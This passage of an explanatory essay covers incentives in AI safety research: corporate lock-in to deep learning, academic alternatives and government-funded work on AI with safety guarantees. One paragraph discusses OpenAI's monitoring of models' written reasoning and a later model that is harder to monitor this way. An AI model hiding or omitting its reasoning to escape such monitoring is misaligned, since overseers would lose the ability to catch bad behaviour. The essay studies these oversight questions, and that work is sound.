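Company researchers can often study models in ways that academics can't, which helps them work on the core problems. However, Transformer reports that some employees have little more access than academics do.

It also gives them a reason to develop methods that suit their employer's current models. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* listed more monitoring of models' written reasoning among its new safeguards. GPT-6 Astra, released the next month, was harder to monitor this way. The method was still worth using because it could catch some bad behaviour immediately. But the more staff, software and training data a company builds around one method, the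 more that method will cost to replace if later models stop writing out the reasoning that matters.

A safer kind of AI would require a bigger change. Companies have spent enormous sums on deep learning, and a new design would probably perform worse at first, like the losing method in Arthur's example. Companies are plausibly locked in to deep learning as a result, but the problem extends to academia too. Delaney and colleagues note that academics haven't developed a convincing alternative either.

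The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit with no products to sell, had long worked on the mathematical theory that might support a safer design. It moved away from this research because it grew pessimistic about getting significant results in time. The difficulty of this research may therefore explain as much of its neglect as commercial incentives do.

Governments can pay for some of the work that companies have little reason to do. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has committed £59 million to a programme on AI with mathematical guarantees of safety. Its researchers don't need to finish anything in time for a company's next release, but if they succeed, they will still have to persuade companies to build AI differently.
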